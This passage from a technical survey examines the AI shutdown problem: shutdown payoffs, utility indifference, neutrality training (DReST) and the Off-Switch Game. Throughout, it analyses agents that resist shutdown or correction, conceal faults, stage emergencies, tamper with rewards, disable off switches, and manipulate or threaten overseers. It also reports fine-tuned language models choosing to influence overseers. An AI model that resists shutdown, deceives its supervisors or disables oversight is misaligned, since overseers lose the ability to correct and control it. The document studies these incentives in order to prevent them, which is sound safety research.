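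The paper then considers a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, this agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

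AIXI itself has to learn about its environment within a single life. It never observes its own death, so it treats each risky step it survives as evidence that the world is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated chance of dying on the path it actually follows goes to zero, whatever the true risk, though it may still believe that a cliff it has never jumped off is deadly. If the agent doesn't expect to be shut down, the value assigned to shutdown can't influence it. Ordinary training avoids this problem because the designers keep the agent's estimates after a shutdown and start another run. The terminal-state treatment therefore relies on the agent going through many endings.

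### Agents that want to be shut down

Designers can also set the value of shutdown high on purpose. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, with an obstacle that lets people get some use out of them first. In one example, the shutdown button is in a locked safe, and people offer the system access to it in exchange for completed tasks. If the system learns to hack, it will use that ability to open the safe and switch itself off. The goal thus works as a tripwire for an ability its designers fear. Martin and colleagues suggested a similar tripwire based on negative rewards, but added that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

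Goldstein and Robinson see further advantages in making shutdown the goal. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing (for example, as computing use below a threshold), and designers can reward the system directly whenever it presses a shutdown button in training. A system that reaches this goal has also stopped acting, whereas one told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep using resources to check.

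They acknowledge the training could go wrong. The system might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disable the shutdown mechanism so it can keep pressing it. If it learned to want temporary shutdowns, it might first build defences against anyone who would make a shutdown permanent.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already raised the main objection to a high payoff. People press a shutdown button when a system does something alarming, so a system that wants them to press it may do harm deliberately. In the two-state problem, suppose the supervisor ends the run only after the agent takes b in s2, which earns nothing. This misbehaviour is worth 0 + 0.5c, while behaving well forever is worth 2, so the agent misbehaves once the payoff c exceeds 4.

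Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious, because if people notice that a system is trying to overpower them so that it can shut down, they can let it shut down. This would limit the harm, but it would also make threats effective, and a system could learn this over many training runs. The safe keeps the system working only if people refuse to open it early, and a capable system may find it easier to frighten them than to finish its tasks.

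### Paying the agent for what it loses

Soares and colleagues look for a payoff that creates neither problem, using a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press the button, the agent's utility is U_N, the programmers' first attempt at describing what they want. If they press it, the agent's utility is U_S, which is c if the agent shuts down and less if it does anything else.

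They set five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. It should build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands. Subject to these four conditions, it should pursue U_N.

For illustration, give the agent three possible first actions:

| First action | Chance of a press | U_N if nobody presses | Expected utility |
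|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 40% | 10 | 6 + 0.4c |
| Conceal a fault | 10% | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Stage an emergency | 70% | 9 | 2.7 + 0.7c |

The agent conceals the fault if c is below 7 and stages the emergency if c is above 11. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that any action that loses reward but makes a press less likely is worthwhile if the payoff is low enough, and any action that loses reward but makes a press more likely is worthwhile if the payoff is high enough.

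The safe range for c narrows as the penalty for manipulation shrinks. If concealing and staging each reduce the agent's reward by 0.1 instead of 1, the agent keeps working normally only when c is between 9.7 and 10.1. If the penalty is almost zero, only c = 10 is left. This is the most reward the agent can get when nobody presses the button, and the value Soares and colleagues choose for their model. The need for such precision is one reason other researchers would rather train agents directly to be neutral about how long they run.

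A single constant also stops working once some situations are more valuable than others. Change the reward for a in s2 from 1 to 3, and the best policy is worth 3.33 from s1 and 4.67 from s2. A payoff of 4.67 is right for a shutdown in s2, but it would make an agent in s1 want to be shut down at once. The payoff therefore has to depend on the state. Let p be the probability of a shutdown in state s, C(s) the payoff for it, and W(s) the value of going on:

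```
V(s) = p × C(s) + (1 − p) × W(s)
```

If C(s) = W(s), then V(s) = W(s) for every p, so the agent gains nothing from an action that only changes the probability of a shutdown. C(s) is then a compensatory reward. If the run continues after the intervention, this reward is W(s) minus the value of what follows.

With compensation, the agent in the original two-state problem values a at 2 and b at 1.9. Q-learning settled on the same values when the supervisor overrode it because its estimates left out the loss, whereas compensation includes the loss and then adds the same amount back.

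The idea comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, which describes a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that minds being destroyed has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it misbehaves. Armstrong asks what would change if the AI were indifferent. In the three-step model, utility indifference leaves U_N as it is when nobody presses the button and adds a correction to U_S when somebody does:

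```
U_S + E[U_N | no press, a1] − E[U_S | press, a1]
```

Here a1 is the agent's first action and E is the expected value. In the agent's expected utility after a press, the two U_S terms cancel, leaving E[U_N | no press, a1]. Its expected utility without a press is the same, so it chooses a1 to maximise this value, and the chance of a press doesn't affect its choice.

The known failures follow from that expression. The agent places no value on a working button, a weakness it shares with learners that ignore overrides. Arbital's first aim for utility indifference is that the agent should want to preserve the button, and the correction alone doesn't achieve this. Because U_S also cancels, the agent has no reason to prepare for a good shutdown, for instance by maintaining a brake it uses only when shutting down.

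The agent also chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, which is the effective disbelief that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if nobody presses the button but leaves a furnace burning unattended if someone does. Another is worth 9.9 and is safe either way. The agent picks the first plan even if a press is 99% likely.

Finally, conditioning on "no press" can mislead the agent about the task itself. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the programmers always press the button when it is about to pay 0. The gamble always pays 10 when nobody presses, so the agent prefers it to a certain 8, even though the gamble would pay only 5 on average without the presses. Deleting the runs in which someone grabbed the robot on the icy ramp causes the same bias. Paying the agent W(s) when the button is pressed avoids this bias, because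 an agent that was about to earn 0 receives 0.

### Termination and truncation

Engineers face a version of this choice whenever they train an agent in simulation. They rarely let a simulated robot run forever. They reset it after, say, 1,000 steps so that it meets more varied situations, and the learning code has to put some value on the state the robot had reached. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish endings that belong to the task, such as the robot falling over, from cuts that the engineers make only to help training. The usual names are now termination and truncation, and the update targets are:

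```
termination:  target = r
truncation:   target = r + γ × V̂(s′)
```

V̂(s′) is the agent's current estimate of the value of continuing from s′, the state it has just reached. A terminal state with payoff c gives a target of r + γ × c. Termination sets c to 0, and truncation sets c to V̂(s′).

Suppose a run ends on arrival in s2, which the agent correctly values at 2. If the code treats the ending as a termination, the target for a in s1 is 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. If it treats the ending as a truncation, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as with c = 2. Bootstrapping at the truncation therefore provides the compensatory reward without anyone having to calculate it in advance.

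However, this method is only as good as its estimate of s2's value. If the supervisor ends every run on arrival in s2, the agent never learns that value, and c stays at its starting estimate. If that estimate is 0, a in s1 is worth 1 and the agent avoids s2, but if it is 10, a is worth 6 and the agent goes to s2 every time. Pardo and colleagues note that their method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend starting runs from varied states, which would solve the problem here if some runs started in s2.

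In one of their experiments, an agent moved around a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, and every run stopped after three steps. Q-learning that treated the time limit as a termination always went to the nearer goal, while Q-learning that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go to the more valuable one. They also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Trained on runs of only 200 steps, with bootstrapping at the time limit, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

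The Hopper agent behaved very differently when the time limit was a real ending and the agent could see how much time it had left. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain some distance, and it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. An agent that can see a terminal state with a payoff of 0 approaching has no incentive to affect what happens afterwards, and a warehouse robot could drop its box for the same reason.

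Most designers use their software's default value of c without thinking about it. When Pardo and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI's Gym, then a standard collection of training environments, treated time limits as terminations by default. The team had to remove this feature and change their PPO code so that the agent would bootstrap at the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reported that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved the results of some simulated walkers, but that researchers often overlooked this choice or didn't document it.

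Gym's successor, *Gymnasium* (2024), now distinguishes termination from truncation. It describes termination as entering an absorbing state with a reward of 0, and truncation as cutting the episode off, after which the learning algorithm uses an estimate of the final state's value. In its example, a racing agent should optimise for exactly the set number of laps if the race terminates after them, but should drive as if the race will continue if it is only truncated there.

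*rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for calculating how much credit each action deserves, follows the same convention. It uses a value of 0 after a termination and, after a truncation, a continuation value that the training code supplies. The code can't set c to the next value in memory, because that value belongs to an unrelated state at the start of another run.

Human shutdown fits neither of *Gymnasium*'s definitions well. A termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and a truncation depends on how much time has passed. A supervisor who shuts the robot down because it has entered s2 is responding to the state, but the run could have continued. Pardo and colleagues would bootstrap at any ending that the environment didn't cause, so whether they would bootstrap here depends on whether the supervisor is part of the environment. She arguably is if she will always be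 there, but not if she leaves after training. Designers who want shutdown to have some other value c can mark the ending as a termination and add γ × c to the last reward. For c = 2 in the two-state problem, that means adding 1.

### Endings the agent should avoid

In research on safe exploration, engineers end runs so that the agent will learn to avoid whatever triggered the ending. The usual model is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate total of costs below a limit. For example, it might have to reach a goal without stepping in lava. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns such a task into an ordinary MDP by ending the run with a fixed payoff as soon as the total exceeds the limit.

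They prove that, for deterministic tasks of a fixed length, if the payoff is low enough, the best policy in this early-terminated MDP is also the best policy in the constrained task. A policy that respects the limit never triggers the ending, so it earns the same in both versions. A policy that breaks the limit earns what it collected before the ending plus the payoff, and a low enough payoff makes that total worse than what the best policy within the limit earns. In the two-state problem, any c below 1.3 keeps the agent out of s2.

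Ending runs early also keeps the agent from exploring forbidden states. If 40 of 100 states are forbidden and the agent can't leave them once it enters, then in the worst case a learner on the original task loses at least 1.6 times as much reward during training as a suitable learner on the early-terminated version. But the runs are short, so the agent sees few states and may behave badly in unfamiliar ones. Sun and colleagues address this with a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps and helps the policy generalise.

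In a maze with lava, the combination succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs on the easy version and 8 out of 10 on the hard one. TD3, the algorithm it builds on, succeeded in 2 out of 10 on each. Two established methods for constrained tasks succeeded in at most 4 out of 10 on the easy version and 1 out of 10 on the hard one.

A low payoff works well here because the simulator detects every step into the lava, so the agent can avoid termination only by staying out. If a person has to notice the agent entering the lava and press a button, the agent can also avoid termination by going where she can't see it. The low payoff encourages both avoiding the lava and hiding from her, just as it makes concealing a fault worthwhile in the three-step model.

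### Nayebi's no-go result

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in general. His result covers agents that maximise expected discounted reward in a finite decision process, where they may see only part of the state. He assumes that the process contains three things:

- an action OFF, which always leads to a terminal state with a reward of 0 forever;
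- an action REWIRE, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward;
- a set of catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but where the agent's reward is positive.

The proposition is that no reward function satisfies all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across every process of this kind. The proof has one step for each of the three elements. OFF is worth 0, so the agent won't choose it when continuing is worth more. REWIRE is worth more than any course of action without tampering, so the agent takes it. And if a highly rewarded state lies beyond the catastrophic ones, the agent passes through them to reach it.

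The first step of the proof covers the case c = 0. It doesn't apply if the designers add a compensating reward that makes OFF worth as much as continuing. It also doesn't apply if all ordinary rewards are negative, but the agent would then switch itself off without being asked, which violates a different condition. The other two steps hold regardless of how training represents shutdown. An agent that is indifferent to its off switch would still alter its reward if it could, and would still bring about a catastrophe that its reward function favours unless someone switched it off first.

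Nayebi's remedy is to build the reward from five separate parts, ranked in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task. He weights them so that the safety parts dominate the task. In a single-round game, the agent earns +1 for deference if it waits for human approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. He proves that every optimal policy in this game waits. Because deference outweighs the task, the designers no longer have to find a payoff that exactly balances the task's value.

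The weighted parts still add up to one number per round, so an agent that could replace that number with a larger constant would have the same reason to do so as before. Nayebi proves his guarantees only for games without such an action.

His guarantee for many rounds also requires that the advantage of deferring now exceed anything the agent could gain or lose later. He notes that increasing the weight on deference can't achieve this when the discount is 1/2 or more, and that designers would then have to clip the rewards. With a discount of 0.99, which is common in practice, his bound on later effects is 198 times the largest reward in one round, while the advantage of deferring is at most twice that reward. Clipping the task reward alone wouldn't be enough, because the later rewards for deference already exceed that limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that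 fails it might still defer, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

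## Training agents to be neutral about how long they run

A compensatory reward has to make shutdown exactly as valuable as continuing. If the reward is too small, the agent has an incentive to prevent shutdown, and if it is too large, the agent has an incentive to cause it. Elliott Thornley and his collaborators keep shutdown as a terminal state but train the agent to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, instead of looking for the right reward.

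### Why a preference about shutdown is a problem

The proposal responds to a theorem that Thornley published in 2024, which Thorstad (2026) restates and examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent with a shutdown button can leave the button alone, with some probability that someone presses it. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers that probability, or press the button itself, which raises it. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

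In the two-state problem with a shutdown payoff of 0, continuing from s2 is worth 1.9. If the button has a 0.5 chance of being pressed, leaving it alone is worth 0.95. Lowering that chance to 0.1 is worth 1.71, and raising it to 0.9 is worth 0.19, so the agent tries to prevent the press.

The proof makes six assumptions. A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- **Menu-independence:** how the agent ranks two options doesn't depend on which others are available.
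- **Transitivity:** if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Monotonicity:** a larger chance of the better of two lotteries is at least as good as a smaller chance.
- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:** moving probability between outcomes the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- **Backward induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose later and uses the predictions to evaluate its options now.
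- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation:** the agent cares about what happens, but not about whether it tampered with the button along the way.

Thorstad contests only the last one. An agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and evading it, even if everything else were the same. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering by hand. Thorstad answers that designers would need to train this aversion by hand only if the agent were already disposed to ignore urgent human warnings, and the theorem doesn't establish that it would be.

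Thornley's own proposed solution is an agent that has no preference between being shut down and continuing, because the theorem doesn't apply to such an agent. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) note that proofs showing agents will often have incentives to cause or prevent shutdown also assume complete preferences. An agent has complete preferences if, for every pair of outcomes, it either prefers one or values both equally. Thornley and colleagues propose training agents with incomplete preferences.

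### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A trajectory is everything that happens in a run up to shutdown. The proposed condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

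Suppose an agent always chooses a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chooses at random between either long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. It can't regard the short run as equally good as both long runs, because then it would have to regard the long runs as equally good. Decision theorists call this kind of missing comparison a preferential gap. No utility function can represent the agent's choices, because it would give each run a number and so rank them all.

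A preferential gap is less fragile than the indifference a compensatory reward creates. In the two-state problem, a shutdown payoff of 2 makes the agent indifferent, but if continuing becomes worth 2.1, the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST would keep choosing at random after the same improvement, so designers wouldn't need to match the two values exactly.

### A reward that falls with repetition

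To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times. Each pass is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

```
λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (c / m)
```

N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series in which the agent chose the same length as this time, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. The divisor m is the largest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out worth the same.

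Take two lengths, λ = 0.9, and an agent that always collects everything it can. If it has chosen the long run every time so far, its next run is worth:

| Mini-episode | If it chooses long again | If it switches to short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 27.6 |

The agent would do best by taking turns between the lengths, but the designers make sure that it can't tell one mini-episode from another. All it can do is settle on a probability for each length. Over 64 mini-episodes, always choosing long earns 18.8 in total, while choosing each length half the time earns about 66.9 on average. Within each length the agent still earns more by collecting more coins. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximises the expected return does as well as possible on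 two measures:

```
Neutrality = − Σ_l P(l) × log₂ P(l)
Usefulness = Σ_l P(l) × E[C | l] / (highest possible E[C | l])
```

P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, and E[C | l] is the expected value of the coins it collects in runs of that length. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices across run lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

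### Results in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST in nine small grids with coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 mini-episodes.

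The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for Neutrality and 0.94 for Usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, because each run trains both the choice of length and the collecting.

Both groups learned with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. Standard Q-learning would not work with DReST because it learns to always take the highest-valued action rather than a mixture of actions. Q-learning does achieve safe interruptibility, but Orseau and Armstrong doubted that policy search does. Designers who train neural networks with policy gradients can therefore use DReST where the safe interruptibility guarantee is unavailable.

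The divisor m could be a problem outside a grid, where nobody knows the best possible result for each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran another test without it, varying the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A lower λ would widen this range. An agent that chooses one length 89% of the time still scores 0.5, but they argue that a biased mixture is enough for their purpose.

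In these tests each agent learned a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. They used two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. The scores on the new grids, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
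| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, but the DReST agents did better on new ones, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suggest that random choices stop a network from memorising its training grids, as other ways of adding randomness do. If so, designers could get the same benefit without DReST. The Usefulness scores also don't show which agents collected more coins overall. An agent that always takes the long run may collect more coins and still score lower, because the score compares it with the best possible long run.

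### From random choices to leaving the button alone

According to Thornley and colleagues, an agent that chooses run lengths at random need not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because these are different kinds of choice. In the grid, the agent decides how long the run will be, while outside it an agent can only change the probability of each length. Resisting might reduce the chance of an early shutdown from 99% to 1%, but a short run and a long run both remain possible either way. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent always sees its options this way, because if it assigned a length zero probability, no later evidence could change its mind.

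The next step in the argument is the principle that an agent without a preference between run lengths shouldn't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Similarly, if a wheel at an ice cream shop decides your flavour and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley and colleagues expect training to produce agents that follow this principle, because an agent that breaks it gives something up for a shift in probability that it could have had without loss by choosing differently elsewhere.

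Resisting shutdown usually takes time or resources, so an agent that won't give up anything to run longer won't resist. The precise assumption is that for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that leaves the same run lengths possible, is at least as good for the agent at each length, and is better at one or more.

This assumption can fail. A neutral robot would still break off a stop button that catches on the shelves, because it works faster without the button however long the run lasts. It would also build a subagent that ignores shutdown if doing so improved its results for every run length.

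Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that POST and some further conditions imply a property called Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent with this property maximises expected utility as if it could not affect the probabilities of the different run lengths. An agent with utility indifference instead plans as if nobody will press the button. In the furnace example, an agent with Neutrality+ takes the 99% chance of a press as given, so it chooses the safe plan, provided that it counts the burning furnace as bad when comparing short runs.

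### Language models that can pay for more time

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the coin problem. They tested it on 1,000 prompts with larger coin values than it had seen in training. The model trained with DReST always picked the better coin for its chosen length, and it chose the long run 436 times. The same model trained with an ordinary reward chose the long run every time. Unlike in the grids, DReST took considerably longer than the ordinary reward to reach maximum Usefulness.

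Both models then received 100 prompts in which influencing a human overseer would raise the expected reward but reduce oversight. The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trains two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on prompts that describe ordinary tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offers a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long one. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, DReST raised Neutrality from 0.009 to 0.998 for Qwen and from 0.709 to 0.999 for Llama, and both models almost never picked the worse result.

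Another 500 prompts test whether the models will pay to change when shutdown happens, which they had not practised. In one, the model is drafting a mayor's speech:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time changing them | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

Changing the odds raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length, so a neutral agent should never change them. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's average probability of changing them was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. DReST training lowered these averages to 0.30 and 0.23. The share of prompts on which changing the odds was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

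This is evidence that training on choices between fixed lengths partly carries over to choices about odds. If Qwen samples its answers according to their probabilities, it still gives something up to get a later shutdown about three times in ten. Designers could have it always give its most likely answer, but then it would no longer choose run lengths at random. The comparison is with the models before any fine-tuning, so some of the change could come from practice with this style of prompt.

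On control prompts, Qwen tended to change the odds when this improved the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when doing so didn't lower the score. Llama was reluctant to change them even when this improved the score at every length, so it seems to have learned something closer to avoiding any influence on the shutdown time than to neutrality. That may be safer, but it isn't what the theory predicts.

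### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better and that an agent that ignores this performs worse. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button, and only the long run leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, whereas a neutral agent presses it half the time and can still have a perfect Usefulness score.

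He compares it to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion. This reasoning ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how the button affects the length of its run.

The reward lost to neutrality has no upper limit. If a short run yields 1 and a long run 10, the ordinary agent earns 10 and the neutral agent averages 5.5. If the long run yields 1,000 instead, the neutral agent averages almost 500 less than the ordinary agent. With two lengths, the neutral agent always averages at least half the reward of the better one. But with ten equally likely lengths, only one of which leaves time to finish the job, it finishes one time in ten. Thorstad adds that designers should establish how serious shutdown resistance is before they accept such a loss.

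Thornley and colleagues deliberately chose a definition of Usefulness that doesn't score agents by total coins. Under that score, the best agent would always choose the longer run, and they think an advanced agent with that preference might resist shutdown. They also don't expect deployed agents to keep choosing run lengths at random, because a deployed agent faces uncertain lengths and can't select one. Cullen and colleagues cite Thornley's argument that an agent with Neutrality+ would still be useful in deployment, since it would act like an ordinary agent that is certain it can't change how long it will run. They say they haven't yet tested this.

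That answers the worry about an agent that abandons half its jobs at random, but the agent still gives up whatever it could gain by extending its run. In the speech example, the neutral choice loses half a point. If people decide how long a system runs, they can extend the run themselves and lose little. The loss is greater when a system works unattended and no person knows that it needs another hour.

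Whether this drawback is acceptable also depends on how reliably training produces neutrality. Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a second line of defence for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so it has to hold when other training fails. They expect it to be easier to train than good goals because it is simple and the length of a run is easy to observe. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

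### Overrides that leave the length unchanged

An agent that is neutral about how long it runs can still resist an override that doesn't end the run. Suppose every run in the two-state problem lasts 100 steps, and the supervisor sometimes forces action b in s2. Runs with and without overrides have the same length, so under POST the agent may prefer the one with more reward. Each override reduces the agent's reward by 1, and the agent will give up any smaller amount of reward to prevent one. It could do this by avoiding s2 or by disabling the supervisor's controls.

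DReST doesn't change this. When only one length is possible, k is 1 and N is always i − 1, so the exponent in the formula is 0. The agent receives the ordinary reward divided by a constant, so it learns whatever its algorithm would have learned about overrides without DReST.

An override can still fall under the condition if it changes when the run ends. Designers could also treat each override as the end of a run and let the agent start a new one afterwards, as Gunter and colleagues suggest for agents that have finished training. A neutral agent would then have no reason to give up anything to keep its current run going. This works only if the agent doesn't care what happens after the run ends. If it also cares about the reward it gets after regaining control, the two runs count as a single trajectory under POST, and the agent again has a reason to avoid the override in the middle.

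## Interventions as information the agent should learn from

Safe interruptibility, compensatory rewards and neutrality are all meant to keep an intervention from changing what the agent aims for. But supervisors often stop a robot because it was about to do something they didn't want, and a robot that learns nothing from being stopped will probably try the same thing again. The third position treats being stopped as evidence about what people want.

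This position also drops Orseau and Armstrong's assumption that the reward function is correct. If the designers got it wrong, an override could be the first sign of the mistake.

### The Off-Switch Game

The standard model of this idea comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot works for a human and wants whatever she wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to her is U. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

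- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to throw out a pile of boxes by the door. It estimates a 60% chance that the boxes are rubbish, in which case removing them is worth 10, and a 40% chance that they are an order awaiting collection, in which case removing them is worth −10.

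| Option | Rubbish (60%) | Order (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the human prevents the mistake and allows everything else. The robot would therefore give up as much as 4 to keep its off switch working. An agent that ignores overrides, or receives compensation for them, places no value on the switch.

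Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options. If the human always makes the right choice,

```
Δ = the smaller of  P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]  and  P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]
```

In the example these are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

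The result depends on the human's choice being connected to U. Suppose the robot treats her as part of the environment, like lightning, and expects a shutdown 40% of the time whatever the boxes are. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot does better by acting at once. The terminal-state treatment models a fixed-probability shutdown this way, which is why it needs a carefully chosen payoff.

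### How good the human's judgement has to be

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the boxes are rubbish, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the robot defers only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. When the stakes are equal, the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

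A robot can be right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. If the robot is completely certain of U, the value of its action to the human, any chance of human error makes waiting for the human's decision worse than deciding for itself.

They also study a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability

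```
π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))
```

where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 5, she makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 and 45% of the time when they are 1. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

```
Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)
```

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and a correction is a human choice that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's corrections aren't random, and this gain is larger when the robot is more uncertain. The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random.

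*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the robot has many actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could look up the boxes in a delivery list might disable the switch, read the list and then decide for itself.

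### Agents with the wrong beliefs

The robot's uncertainty has to include the possibility its designers overlooked. If they never considered that boxes by the door might be an order, the robot assigns that a probability of 0, and no evidence can raise it. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, by Ryan Carey, works through a series of such cases. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the Off-Switch Game belongs. In these models a machine infers a person's reward function from what she does.) An agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action is harmless half the time and disastrous the other half, and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function:

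| | Harmless (50%) | Disastrous (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty agent values it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty agent is still uncertain and learns from the human's advice. But the risky action looks better to it than the safe one in both columns, so her advice can't change its choice. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and the action is disastrous, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

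Carey then adds an off switch in several ways:

- **The human can recommend shutdown after the agent takes the risky action.** The faulty agent ignores her, because continuing looks better to it than stopping. The average result is still negative.
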